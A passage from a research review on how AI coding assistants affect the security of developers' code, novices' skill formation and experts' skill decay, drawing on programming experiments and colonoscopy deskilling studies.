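The 2024 freelancers also knew they were taking part in research, whereas those in 2019 thought they had a real client. This probably matters less, because Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the 2019 study openly in *Replication* (2020) and found that the deception hadn't had a large effect.

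In the 2024 groups that were asked for security, people who used AI generally did better than those who didn't. The largest gap was in the group given both instructions, where the 13 AI users averaged 4.6 on their first submission and the seven non-users averaged 0.9. But Yardim and colleagues didn't decide who in that group used AI. The seven non-users had ignored an explicit instruction to use it, and six of them submitted code that gave passwords no real protection. They may have read the task less carefully or been less willing to follow it.

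The group given only the security instruction provides a fairer comparison, because its non-users weren't disobeying an instruction to use AI. The 11 AI users in this group averaged 4.2, and the nine non-users averaged 3.7. This difference is compatible with a modest benefit from AI or with none. People who choose to use AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

Comparing the two groups that received security instructions avoids this problem because participants were assigned to them at random. But the extra instruction to use AI hardly changed behaviour, since 13 people used AI in the group that received it and 11 did in the group that didn't. The small difference between the groups' scores (3.3 and 4.0) is therefore very weak evidence of how AI affects security.

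### How an assistant can help and still leave passwords exposed

Yardim and colleagues also ran a smaller study in late 2023, recording the screens of 21 students. Only eight students got the registration page to work, so the numbers aren't much use, but the recordings show how the same assistant could lead to very different results.

One student, who had no security instruction, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt among other suggestions, and the student used all of them except bcrypt. The student said afterwards that they would have stored the password securely if they had been working for a company. Students in 2017 said something very similar, but they did not have a secure solution on the screen.

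Others asked for security but then accepted a less secure method. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to two students who had both instructions, but one didn't want to use an outside library and the other couldn't get bcrypt to import. Both asked for a way to avoid outside libraries, and ChatGPT gave them SHA-256. One of them had asked only how to hash a password, and ChatGPT left out the salt, which lowered that student's score to 2.

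The only perfect score in either of Yardim's studies also involved AI. A student who already knew about hashing and salting read a security guide, chose Argon2, and then asked Microsoft Copilot for the code.

Copying code was common long before AI assistants. In the earlier student studies, every student who stored passwords securely had copied the code for it from the internet. Most of Yardim's students who achieved some security copied the code from an assistant instead. This change could make code more or less secure, depending on whether ChatGPT's answers are safer than the blog posts students used to find.

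### A larger experiment with Gemini

Jost and colleagues used a broader task and controlled AI use more strictly. They recruited freelancers on Upwork to write part of a web application where people register, log in, and manage a list of links. One group had to work without AI, one had to use the free version of Google's Gemini, and one the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked each program for five kinds of flaw and gave it one point for each kind it avoided.

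Of the 159 developers in the final sample, 138 submitted working programs. The average security scores were 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. No pairwise difference was statistically significant, though the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

These results don't support the idea that AI makes code less secure, and they lean slightly the other way. They don't rule out a small effect in either direction, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium one. The researchers also removed 30 people who hadn't followed the rules, including seven who used AI when they weren't supposed to. Removing people after random assignment can make groups less comparable, since people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them.

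The separate flaws show a clearer pattern than the averages. The table gives the share of working programs that had each one:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

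Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's text run as code in another user's browser. Cross-site request forgery lets a malicious website send requests to another site as a user who is logged in there. Nearly every program was vulnerable to request forgery, whether or not the developer used AI.

Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords and SQL injection, which many developers already knew about. In the survey afterwards, 19 participants mentioned taking measures against SQL injection, but only four mentioned request forgery and two mentioned cross-site scripting. Perhaps developers asked Gemini only about the dangers they knew. Jost and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't have the participants' prompts. They also didn't test whether the differences for individual flaws could be due to chance.

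Programming experience did have a statistically significant effect. In the paper's regression table, an increase of one standard deviation in experience multiplies the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.45). The text gives 1.43 in one place, but another sentence agrees with the table. For a developer with a 40% chance of avoiding a particular flaw, that increase in experience would mean a chance of about 45%. This benefit is modest, and some of it may arise because developers who stay in the profession for a long time were better from the start.

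Previous security experience had no significant overall effect. Without AI, developers with and without it scored almost the same (1.81 and 1.80). With paid Gemini, those without security experience scored 2.68 and those with it scored 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may be overconfident, but their measure of experience was very broad, since it counted anyone who had taken a course or worked on security in their spare time.

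### When nobody's code is secure

In a study by Mousavi and colleagues, 44 professional developers each did two programming tasks, one with Copilot and one without it. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a program read a Gmail inbox after the inbox's owner logged in through Google. None of the developers wrote a fully secure solution.

With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program for the harder task, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Those who succeeded took an average of 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without it.

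Copilot made almost no difference to security. In the easier task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version, compared with 19 of 22 without it. Nobody in either group checked that the server's name matched its certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. Without this check, an attacker can present a certificate for a different server and listen in.

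When every solution is insecure, an experiment can't easily detect that one group is worse than another, but it can still show a harm that comparing flaws per program would miss. In the harder task, Copilot doubled the number of working programs, all of which were insecure, and a program has to run before it can expose anyone's email. In a real job, though, most developers would presumably have kept going until their program worked, probably with the same flaws.

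Mousavi's participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, and Jost's were asked to pay attention to it, so a general instruction evidently isn't always enough. The security instruction may have worked so well in the password studies because "Store the password securely" identifies a danger that has a well-known solution. In the Gmail task, a developer had to know about several separate protections, and some of them were missing from every solution.

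### Overconfidence with and without AI

The finding by Perry and colleagues that AI users were more confident in less secure code has not held up consistently. When Jost and colleagues asked developers to rate the security of their solutions on a seven-point scale, the averages were 5.2 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. The groups with slightly higher ratings also had slightly higher security scores. All three groups were still far too optimistic, since the average program had about three of the five flaws.

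In Mousavi's study, every participant who thought their code was secure was wrong. Developers disagreed that they had solved the task securely in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Part of the difference may also have come from unaided developers whose programs didn't work, since failing to finish the Gmail task gave them an obvious reason to doubt the result.

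Developers were also overconfident before they had AI assistants. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice. In the 2019 freelancer study, 30 participants said they would store passwords securely without being asked, but 14 of them had just submitted insecure code. One called MD5 "almost impossible to compromise".

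The 2024 freelancers were overconfident in much the same way. Of the 40 who had the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. In the two groups without the instruction, only 6 of 38 stored them securely. Several developers, including some who hadn't used AI, were sure that Base64 had encrypted their passwords and refused to change anything.

An assistant could increase this confidence by producing neat code with an explanation, or reduce it by pointing out a risk. Both happened in these studies. One of Jost's participants trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it, and another used Gemini to look for problems they had missed. The evidence is strong that developers are overconfident, but mixed on whether AI makes this worse.

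### Why these experiments can't detect a slow decline

These experiments can show whether an assistant changes the code that developers write in a few hours. With the models tested since 2023, there is little sign that it makes the code less secure, at least when someone has asked for security. The experiments can't show whether years of using an assistant weaken a developer's skill, because random assignment tends to balance past use across the groups.

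The 53 developers in Jost's no-AI group did this task without AI, but only one of the study's 159 participants reported not commonly using any AI tool. Random assignment should have made past AI use about the same in all three groups. If that use had already reduced participants' security skill by a third, the no-AI group would have lost as much as the others, and the comparison would look the same as if nobody had lost anything.

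Few of Perry's participants could have been using an AI assistant for long in 2022, so there was hardly any long-term effect to find.

The two freelancer studies come closest to a comparison over time. Among the uninstructed developers in 2024 who reported using no AI, 3 of 13 hashed the passwords at first, compared with 4 of 21 in 2019. This shows no sign of a decline, but the samples were tiny and the two studies recruited different people from different websites. ChatGPT had also been available for less than two years, which may be too short for much skill to fade. The 2019 rate was so low that even a large decline would be hard to see.

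A secure result in one session doesn't show that the developer has the skill either. One of Yardim's students scored 6 out of 7, the industry standard, by pasting in code from ChatGPT, but didn't know what salting was when interviewed afterwards.

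## How AI assistance affects what new developers learn

The student who pasted in good password storage without knowing what salting was finished the task but learned little from it. If the formation hypothesis is right, this happens to newcomers regularly, and they miss skills they would have gained by writing the code themselves. Two experiments from 2026 tested this directly by giving some participants an assistant, taking it away, and comparing their unaided performance with that of participants who never had it. Neither experiment tested security, but both tested debugging and one also tested code reading, and developers need both skills to find vulnerabilities.

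### What a finished answer takes away

Suppose a learner writes a user search by hand and puts the search term directly into the SQL command. Eventually somebody searches for O'Brien and the database returns an error. To fix it, she has to work out why the apostrophe broke the command, which is most of what she needs to understand SQL injection. If an assistant writes the safe version for her, the search for O'Brien works the first time and she has no reason to wonder why.

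New developers learn from writing and explaining code as well as from their errors. Writing code from memory makes a learner retrieve what she knows, and *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) cites a body of research in which people who generate or retrieve information often remember it longer than people who complete the task more easily. Explaining code, even to a computer, also helps because it forces her to connect each step to the next. A finished answer lets her skip this work, although she can still choose to study the answer.

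Developers can hand some of that effort to an assistant without losing anything. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses educational psychologist Paul Kirschner's distinction between offloading and outsourcing. *Offloading* means handing over routine effort, such as remembering whether a placeholder in a query is a question mark or a percent sign. *Outsourcing* means handing over the reasoning, such as deciding to keep user input separate from the command. The same prompt can do either. An experienced developer who asks for a search box already knows how the query should work, so she mostly saves typing. A novice who sends the same prompt hands over the part she needed to learn, and she may not know enough to recognize that she is outsourcing rather than offloading.

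Some physical evidence suggests that people think less hard with an AI assistant. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity, eyes, skin and heart rate while they coded with and without AI. With AI, a brain signal associated with mental effort was lower in the first of two tasks only, and students blinked more in the second only. The skin and heart measurements didn't distinguish the conditions. Effort is only a rough guide to learning, so tests of what people can do afterwards are more useful.

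### Fifty-two programmers learn a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program can start a slow task, such as fetching a record, and do other work until the result arrives. The keyword `await` makes the code wait for that result before going on, and beginners often forget it.

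Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, code reading and debugging. Participants knew that a quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could, and everyone got the same $150.

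The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.74), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of people who coded by hand would beat the average AI user. The 67% is probably a little high, since the gap reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, and the hand-coding group's average in the paper's chart is about 65%.

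The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the group without AI in about 25, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more practice with errors. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. People without AI also saw more errors involving Trio's central ideas, such as the warning Python gives when an `await` is missing. They had to understand that idea to get rid of the warning, which gave them practice with something the quiz later tested. The explanation is convincing, but the researchers didn't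 plan the breakdown by question type in advance or vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, so Anthropic's description of them as mostly junior doesn't fit the paper very well. They were, however, new to Trio. The hand-coding group scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the result may apply whenever a developer has to learn something new, not just early in a career. The study didn't test whether people lose skills they already have.

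### Six ways of using the assistant

The screen recordings showed that people with the assistant used it very differently. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
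| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. This doesn't show that AI is harmless to people who use it to understand their code, because nobody was assigned to a pattern of use. People who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or may have known enough about asynchronous programming to ask good questions. The comparison with the group without AI is also unfair, because it sets the more engaged half of the AI users against everyone who worked by hand, and the more engaged half of that group might have averaged, say, 80%.

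People who kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code scored worst and were also the slowest. They may have learned little because the assistant solved their problems, or they may have asked for so much help because they were struggling. Typing out the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, which suggests that copying by hand isn't useful in itself.

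Other studies have found similar patterns and have the same weakness. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) found that pupils who used a chatbot more, especially to get answers, did worse in exams, but this may be because struggling pupils have more reason to ask for answers.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it (d ≈ −0.42), mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this pattern may partly reflect existing differences between them. Researchers could address this by randomising the advice they give participants on using AI. In a semester-long trial in an introductory programming course, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction was enough to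 get students to write prompts better suited to learning.

### A bug in code they had just built

Sankaranarayanan tested whether novices could repair their own program after losing access to the AI assistant. The 78 participants were students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps who knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a framework for building web pages. They had 90 minutes to build a course scheduler that let users log in, search for courses, enrol, and get a warning if two classes overlapped.

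A third of the participants worked by hand from the official documentation. Another third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside the code editor Cursor without restrictions. The rest had the same assistant, but a plug-in stopped them from adding the assistant's code until they had explained it.

This explanation check appeared whenever someone tried to insert a sizeable piece of AI code. Participants had to explain the code's "causal logic" and how it handled state updates (changes to the data the page tracks). A second model, GPT-4o, graded the answer from 1 to 5. "I added a button so that when you click it the course is added" would get a 1 because it only describes what the user sees. To pass with a 3, a participant had to explain how the parts worked together, for example that `await` makes the app wait for the database's confirmation before it updates the list. Anyone who failed got a few guiding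 questions and had to try again. On average, participants faced the check between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts each time.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and put a bug into their programs by removing `await` from the enrolment code, along with the code that undid a failed enrolment. A newly added course appeared on the page but vanished when the user refreshed, because the server had never saved the course. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

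| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Average score on automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Failed to fix the bug | 8 of 26 (31%) | 20 of 26 (77%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |

The paper's abstract gives the failure rates for unrestricted AI use (77%) and AI use with an explanation check (39%), but omits the 31% rate for people who coded by hand. That comparison matters because the bug might simply have been hard for beginners, but unrestricted AI appears to have raised the failure rate. The difference of 46 percentage points between the unrestricted AI and hand-coding groups has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 70, so its size is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The explanation check brought the failure rate close to that of the hand-coding group. The remaining difference of two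 people is too small to show whether the check fully offset the effect of using AI.

The hand-coding group is still hard to compare with the two AI groups. Its members had met only 42% of the requirements when their time ran out, so they had less code to search. The paper confirms that everyone in the AI groups had a working enrolment system before the bug was added, but it doesn't confirm this for the hand-coding group. The hand-coders had also spent nearly twice as long with their code as the unrestricted group. Some of their advantage may have come from the extra time and the smaller program.

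The explanation check may also have given participants a hint. Its questions repeatedly covered state updates, and the bug was a faulty state update. Among people in that group who fixed the bug, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the check. It might have helped less with a different bug, such as one in the code that detects overlapping classes. The guiding questions were also a form of tutoring, so the experiment can't show that having to explain the code was what helped.

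In Sankaranarayanan's study, the six unrestricted users who fixed the bug had asked the assistant for an explanation 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. This resembles the patterns in the Trio experiment, and in both studies people chose their own way of working.

### Short sessions, immediate tests and old models

Both experiments lasted an afternoon at most, while developers learn over years. Someone who has AI write her first Trio program may learn how it works a month later, when it breaks. The gap could also grow if each thing she doesn't understand makes the next one harder to learn. Longer records exist, but it is hard to identify causes from them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used field data on competitive programmers and found that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones, but it couldn't establish that AI was responsible.

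A difference measured straight after a task could disappear within days, so Bergh and Vassar tested 55 computing students twice, 48 hours apart. The students first did three short exercises in C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%. Both groups then answered ten questions about the exercises without seeing their code, and the ChatGPT users scored 41% against 53%. Two days later the gap remained, at 39% against 52%. By then, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 Google users.

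Two days is still a short time, and both quizzes used the same questions. ChatGPT users also spent only 16 minutes on the exercises, compared with 24 for the other group, so they may have remembered less partly because they finished sooner. That explanation fits the Trio experiment less well, because its two groups took about the same time.

The assistants in these experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and developers have since moved from chat windows to agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, because people don't have to think about what to ask or where to put the answer. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up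 to five lines. Students with the agent worked faster and built more accurate games, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (d > 0.80).

The students then had to add features with only the snippet chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start. The seven agent users who had accepted changes one file at a time understood their code better than those who had accepted everything automatically, but they still scored below the average chatbot user. With only seven people, this is weak evidence against the idea that reviewing code teaches as much as writing it. The agent ran GPT-4.1, so the study shows the effect of a different kind of tool, not of a current model. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for a learner to puzzle over, but it might also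 explain its code better.

The last objection is that these tests measure skills developers no longer need. This is partly true of the recall quiz, since remembering a line of last week's code isn't a valuable skill. It also applies to the repair task, because a current agent would probably find a missing `await` quickly and few employers would forbid developers to use an agent. The objection is weaker against the Trio quiz, which left out questions about writing code, on the grounds that AI can easily correct syntax, and concentrated on what people need to check an assistant's work. How much checking people will still have to do depends on how good the tools become.

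### Courses where AI did no harm, or helped

Results from whole courses are less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. Overall, learning with AI had no statistically significant effect on students' performance (0.14 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). The effect was 0.76 in exams where students could use AI, but those exams show little about what students learned. In exams without AI, it was −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24).

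An average loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment would be hard to reconcile with that interval. Courses could protect students because, unlike a one-off task, they also include lectures, feedback and exercises without AI. In a controlled study by Bassner and colleagues, which *Knowledge Markers* (2026) summarises, students solved a programming task with no AI, with a tutor that gave only advice, or with a general-purpose model. Both AI groups scored better on the exercise and were less frustrated, but the study again found neither a gain nor a clear loss in learning.

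Outside programming, AI has sometimes improved what students can do without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and 0.21 higher on another test a week later. Most AI users treated it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so AI users didn't lose learning time by finishing early. But the tests covered facts and concepts, which an explanation can convey more easily than the ability to debug.

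*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial and has the most encouraging results. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, machine learning and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and classes were randomly assigned to get them immediately or a term later. In exams without AI, students in the classes with the tools gained 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. An effect of 0.3 would move a student from the middle of a class to about the 62nd percentile. The true effect could be much smaller, since one of the confidence intervals goes down to 0.02.

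Most of those instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, much like Sankaranarayanan's explanation check. The trial was too small to show which designs worked, and the courses weren't specifically about programming. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports similar evidence from a programming experiment at Tsinghua University. Learners who worked through problems with several AI agents in a shared coding environment mastered more unseen problems than learners with an AI teacher. Both groups had AI, so the experiment can't show that either learned more than it would have without it.

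Together, these trials make it unlikely that AI always damages learning. They offer less reassurance about junior developers at work, where an assistant will write the whole solution on request and employers want it quickly.

### From debugging to finding vulnerabilities

Nobody in the Trio or course scheduler experiments had to find a vulnerability, so any effect on security skill is an inference. It's more plausible for some flaws than for others. Suppose a developer adds an ownership check to the profile feature:

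```python
if is_owner(user, profile):
    await save(profile)
```

If `is_owner` is an asynchronous function that looks up the profile's owner in a database, this code lets anyone edit any profile. Without `await`, Python doesn't run the check. It creates an object that could run the check later, and treats that object as true. The correct first line is `if await is_owner(user, profile):`. Python may print a warning about the missing `await`, but the program keeps running. The same mistake has the same effect in JavaScript, which gives no warning.

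Trio learners ran into this mistake more often when they worked by hand, and most unrestricted AI users couldn't find it in their course scheduler. A developer who has had to fix it once has a good chance of recognising it here, but one who has never understood `await` could reread the line repeatedly and still see a sensible ownership check.

However, debugging usually starts with a symptom. Participants in the scheduler experiment knew something was wrong because a course had vanished, but the developer who tests this code on her own profile sees it work, so her debugging skill doesn't help unless she suspects a problem. A security reviewer's work is closer to reading code without a symptom, and Shen and Tamkin found the smallest gap in code reading. Their most striking result, on debugging, therefore concerns the skill that carries over less directly to security review.

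Avoiding other vulnerabilities takes knowledge that debugging hardly teaches. A website that stores passwords with unsalted SHA-256 will let people log in correctly for years, so a developer who writes that code by hand sees no error to learn from. This may be why so many students and freelancers stored passwords badly before they had assistants. An assistant could even help by mentioning a danger the learner has never heard of, as ChatGPT did when it recommended bcrypt to a student who hadn't asked about security.

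General programming skill probably helps developers somewhat in writing secure code. In Jost and colleagues' experiment with Gemini, more experienced developers avoided more flaws, but the benefit was modest, and years of experience are a crude measure of skill. If newcomers learn less about programming because they delegate it to AI, their security skill will probably suffer too, but by less than a 15-point gap on a debugging-heavy quiz might suggest.

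## Whether experienced developers lose skills they already have

A newcomer who delegates to an assistant may never learn why a missing `await` disables an ownership check. According to the decay hypothesis, a developer who learned this years ago may forget it if she no longer writes such code. To measure skill decay, researchers have to test the same people at least twice, preferably years apart and without AI both times. The studies of developers only partly meet these conditions, so the argument for decay relies heavily on studies of pilots, doctors and accountants.

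### Which skills fade first

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) conclude from this, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, that hand-eye skills last well with occasional practice if people learned them thoroughly, but cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well people learned them. They see the same difference in aviation rules, which let a pilot fly alone in clear conditions after almost two years without flying, but remove the right to fly on instruments after six months.

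Pilots who supervise an autopilot are supposed to check what it does. To find out whether this keeps their skills up, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. Only two of the pilots ever practised flying without the autopilot or the flight director, which works out the control movements the pilot should make. With both off, the pilots still kept to 47 of the 48 courses they had to follow on arrival.

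The pilots had more trouble when they lost the flight computer and had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them had practised recently. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by nearly 4,700 feet on average. They also struggled to recognise failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

The researchers asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Their performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was running. Supervising a machine may therefore maintain a skill if the supervisor keeps following what the machine is doing. But people whose minds wander may be worse at such tasks to begin with, and the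 researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost.

Security skill is almost entirely cognitive. To see that the profile endpoint lets anyone edit any profile, a developer has to keep track of where `user_id` came from and recognise that something is wrong. She will probably remember for decades that user input is dangerous in general. She is more likely to lose the habit of tracing each value to its source, or forget the details of how her framework checks permissions.

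An experienced developer who loses security skills can probably relearn them faster than she first learned them. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s that he could relearn lists of syllables in less time than he first took to learn them, even when he seemed to have forgotten them. The size of this advantage for finding vulnerabilities is an open question. The developer also has to realise that she needs a refresher, and she won't learn this from flaws she doesn't notice.

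### An illustrative model of skill decay

A simple formula shows how a small yearly loss could add up. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from measurements of developers:

next year's skill = (1 − d) × skill + g × h

Skill runs from 0 for a complete beginner to 1 for an expert. The share of skill that fades each year is d, the most that a year of practice can add is g, and h is the share of work the developer does by hand. Suppose d and g are both 0.1. An expert who writes everything herself loses 0.1 a year and gains it back, so she stays at 1. If she delegates 80% of her work, h falls to 0.2, and after one year her skill is

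0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The table continues the calculation and does the same for a beginner:

| Years | Expert, all by hand | Expert, 20% by hand | Beginner, all by hand | Beginner, 20% by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

After five years, delegation has left the expert and the beginner each 0.33 below the skill level they would otherwise have had. The expert still has two thirds of her skill, while the beginner has only a fifth of what she would have had. If they delegate forever, both end up at a skill level of 0.2.

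These results depend most on the assumption that reviewing the assistant's code gives no practice. If an hour of review gave half as much practice as an hour of writing, the expert would be at 0.84 after five years instead of 0.67, and the beginner at 0.25 instead of 0.08. If it gave as much, neither would lose anything. Review might even give more security practice than writing, as long as the reviewer looks for flaws. The freelancers who left passwords unprotected in 2019 can't have been getting much security practice from writing that code, so they would have lost little by delegating it.

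The yearly rate is also a guess. With d and g both at 0.05, the delegating expert would be at 0.82 after five years, and with both at 0.2 she would be at 0.46. The formula uses the share of work done by hand, but the amount may matter more. If a developer writes as much code as ever and an assistant adds four times as much, her share falls to 20% even though she gets as much practice as before.

Finally, the formula probably underestimates how quickly developers recover lost skills and how well light practice maintains them. It assumes that a lapsed expert relearns no faster than someone reaching her level for the first time, so after five years of delegation and five more of writing everything by hand, she would only be back to 0.81. It also assumes that any reduction in practice lowers skill, but the pilots' hand-eye skills held up with very little practice.

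### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI makes specialists worse at working without it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many the doctor missed, so this share depends on the patients as well as on the doctor's skill.

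In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors alternated between working with and without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

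That is a fall of about a fifth in three months, which seems very fast for doctors with nearly 28 years' experience on average. They had also kept practising, with 648 unassisted examinations after the AI arrived, compared with 795 before. The 648 excludes any from the first 100 examinations at each clinic, which the researchers left out to give doctors time to get used to the system. In the model above, an expert who did half the work by hand for three months would lose about 1% of her skill.

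If AI did cause the fall, it more likely changed how the doctors paid attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. Doctors could carry a habit like that from one day to the next without losing any ability, and a doctor who noticed it might be able to correct it quickly.

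The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have had less time to look for them.

The results on AI days make this explanation more plausible. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was lower than their unassisted rate before AI was introduced, though not significantly after adjustment. In randomised trials, AI has raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average, so the expected rate with AI would have been around 36% if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. Fewer adenomas among the patients would explain the low rates both with and without AI, but so would a decline in the doctors'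 performance that AI only partly offset. The study can't distinguish between the two.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. It was largest, at 12 points, in the clinic that had started with the highest rate (39.7%), and an unusually high rate tends to come down by itself. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change, but these were rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

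van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, propose that the doctors were reallocating skill. When a tool takes over spotting growths, doctors may spend less effort on that and more on exposing the whole bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This is possible, but the study didn't measure whether they got better at anything else. In their reply, the researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

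### Two later studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, hardly any of the gain remained once the doctors stopped using AI.

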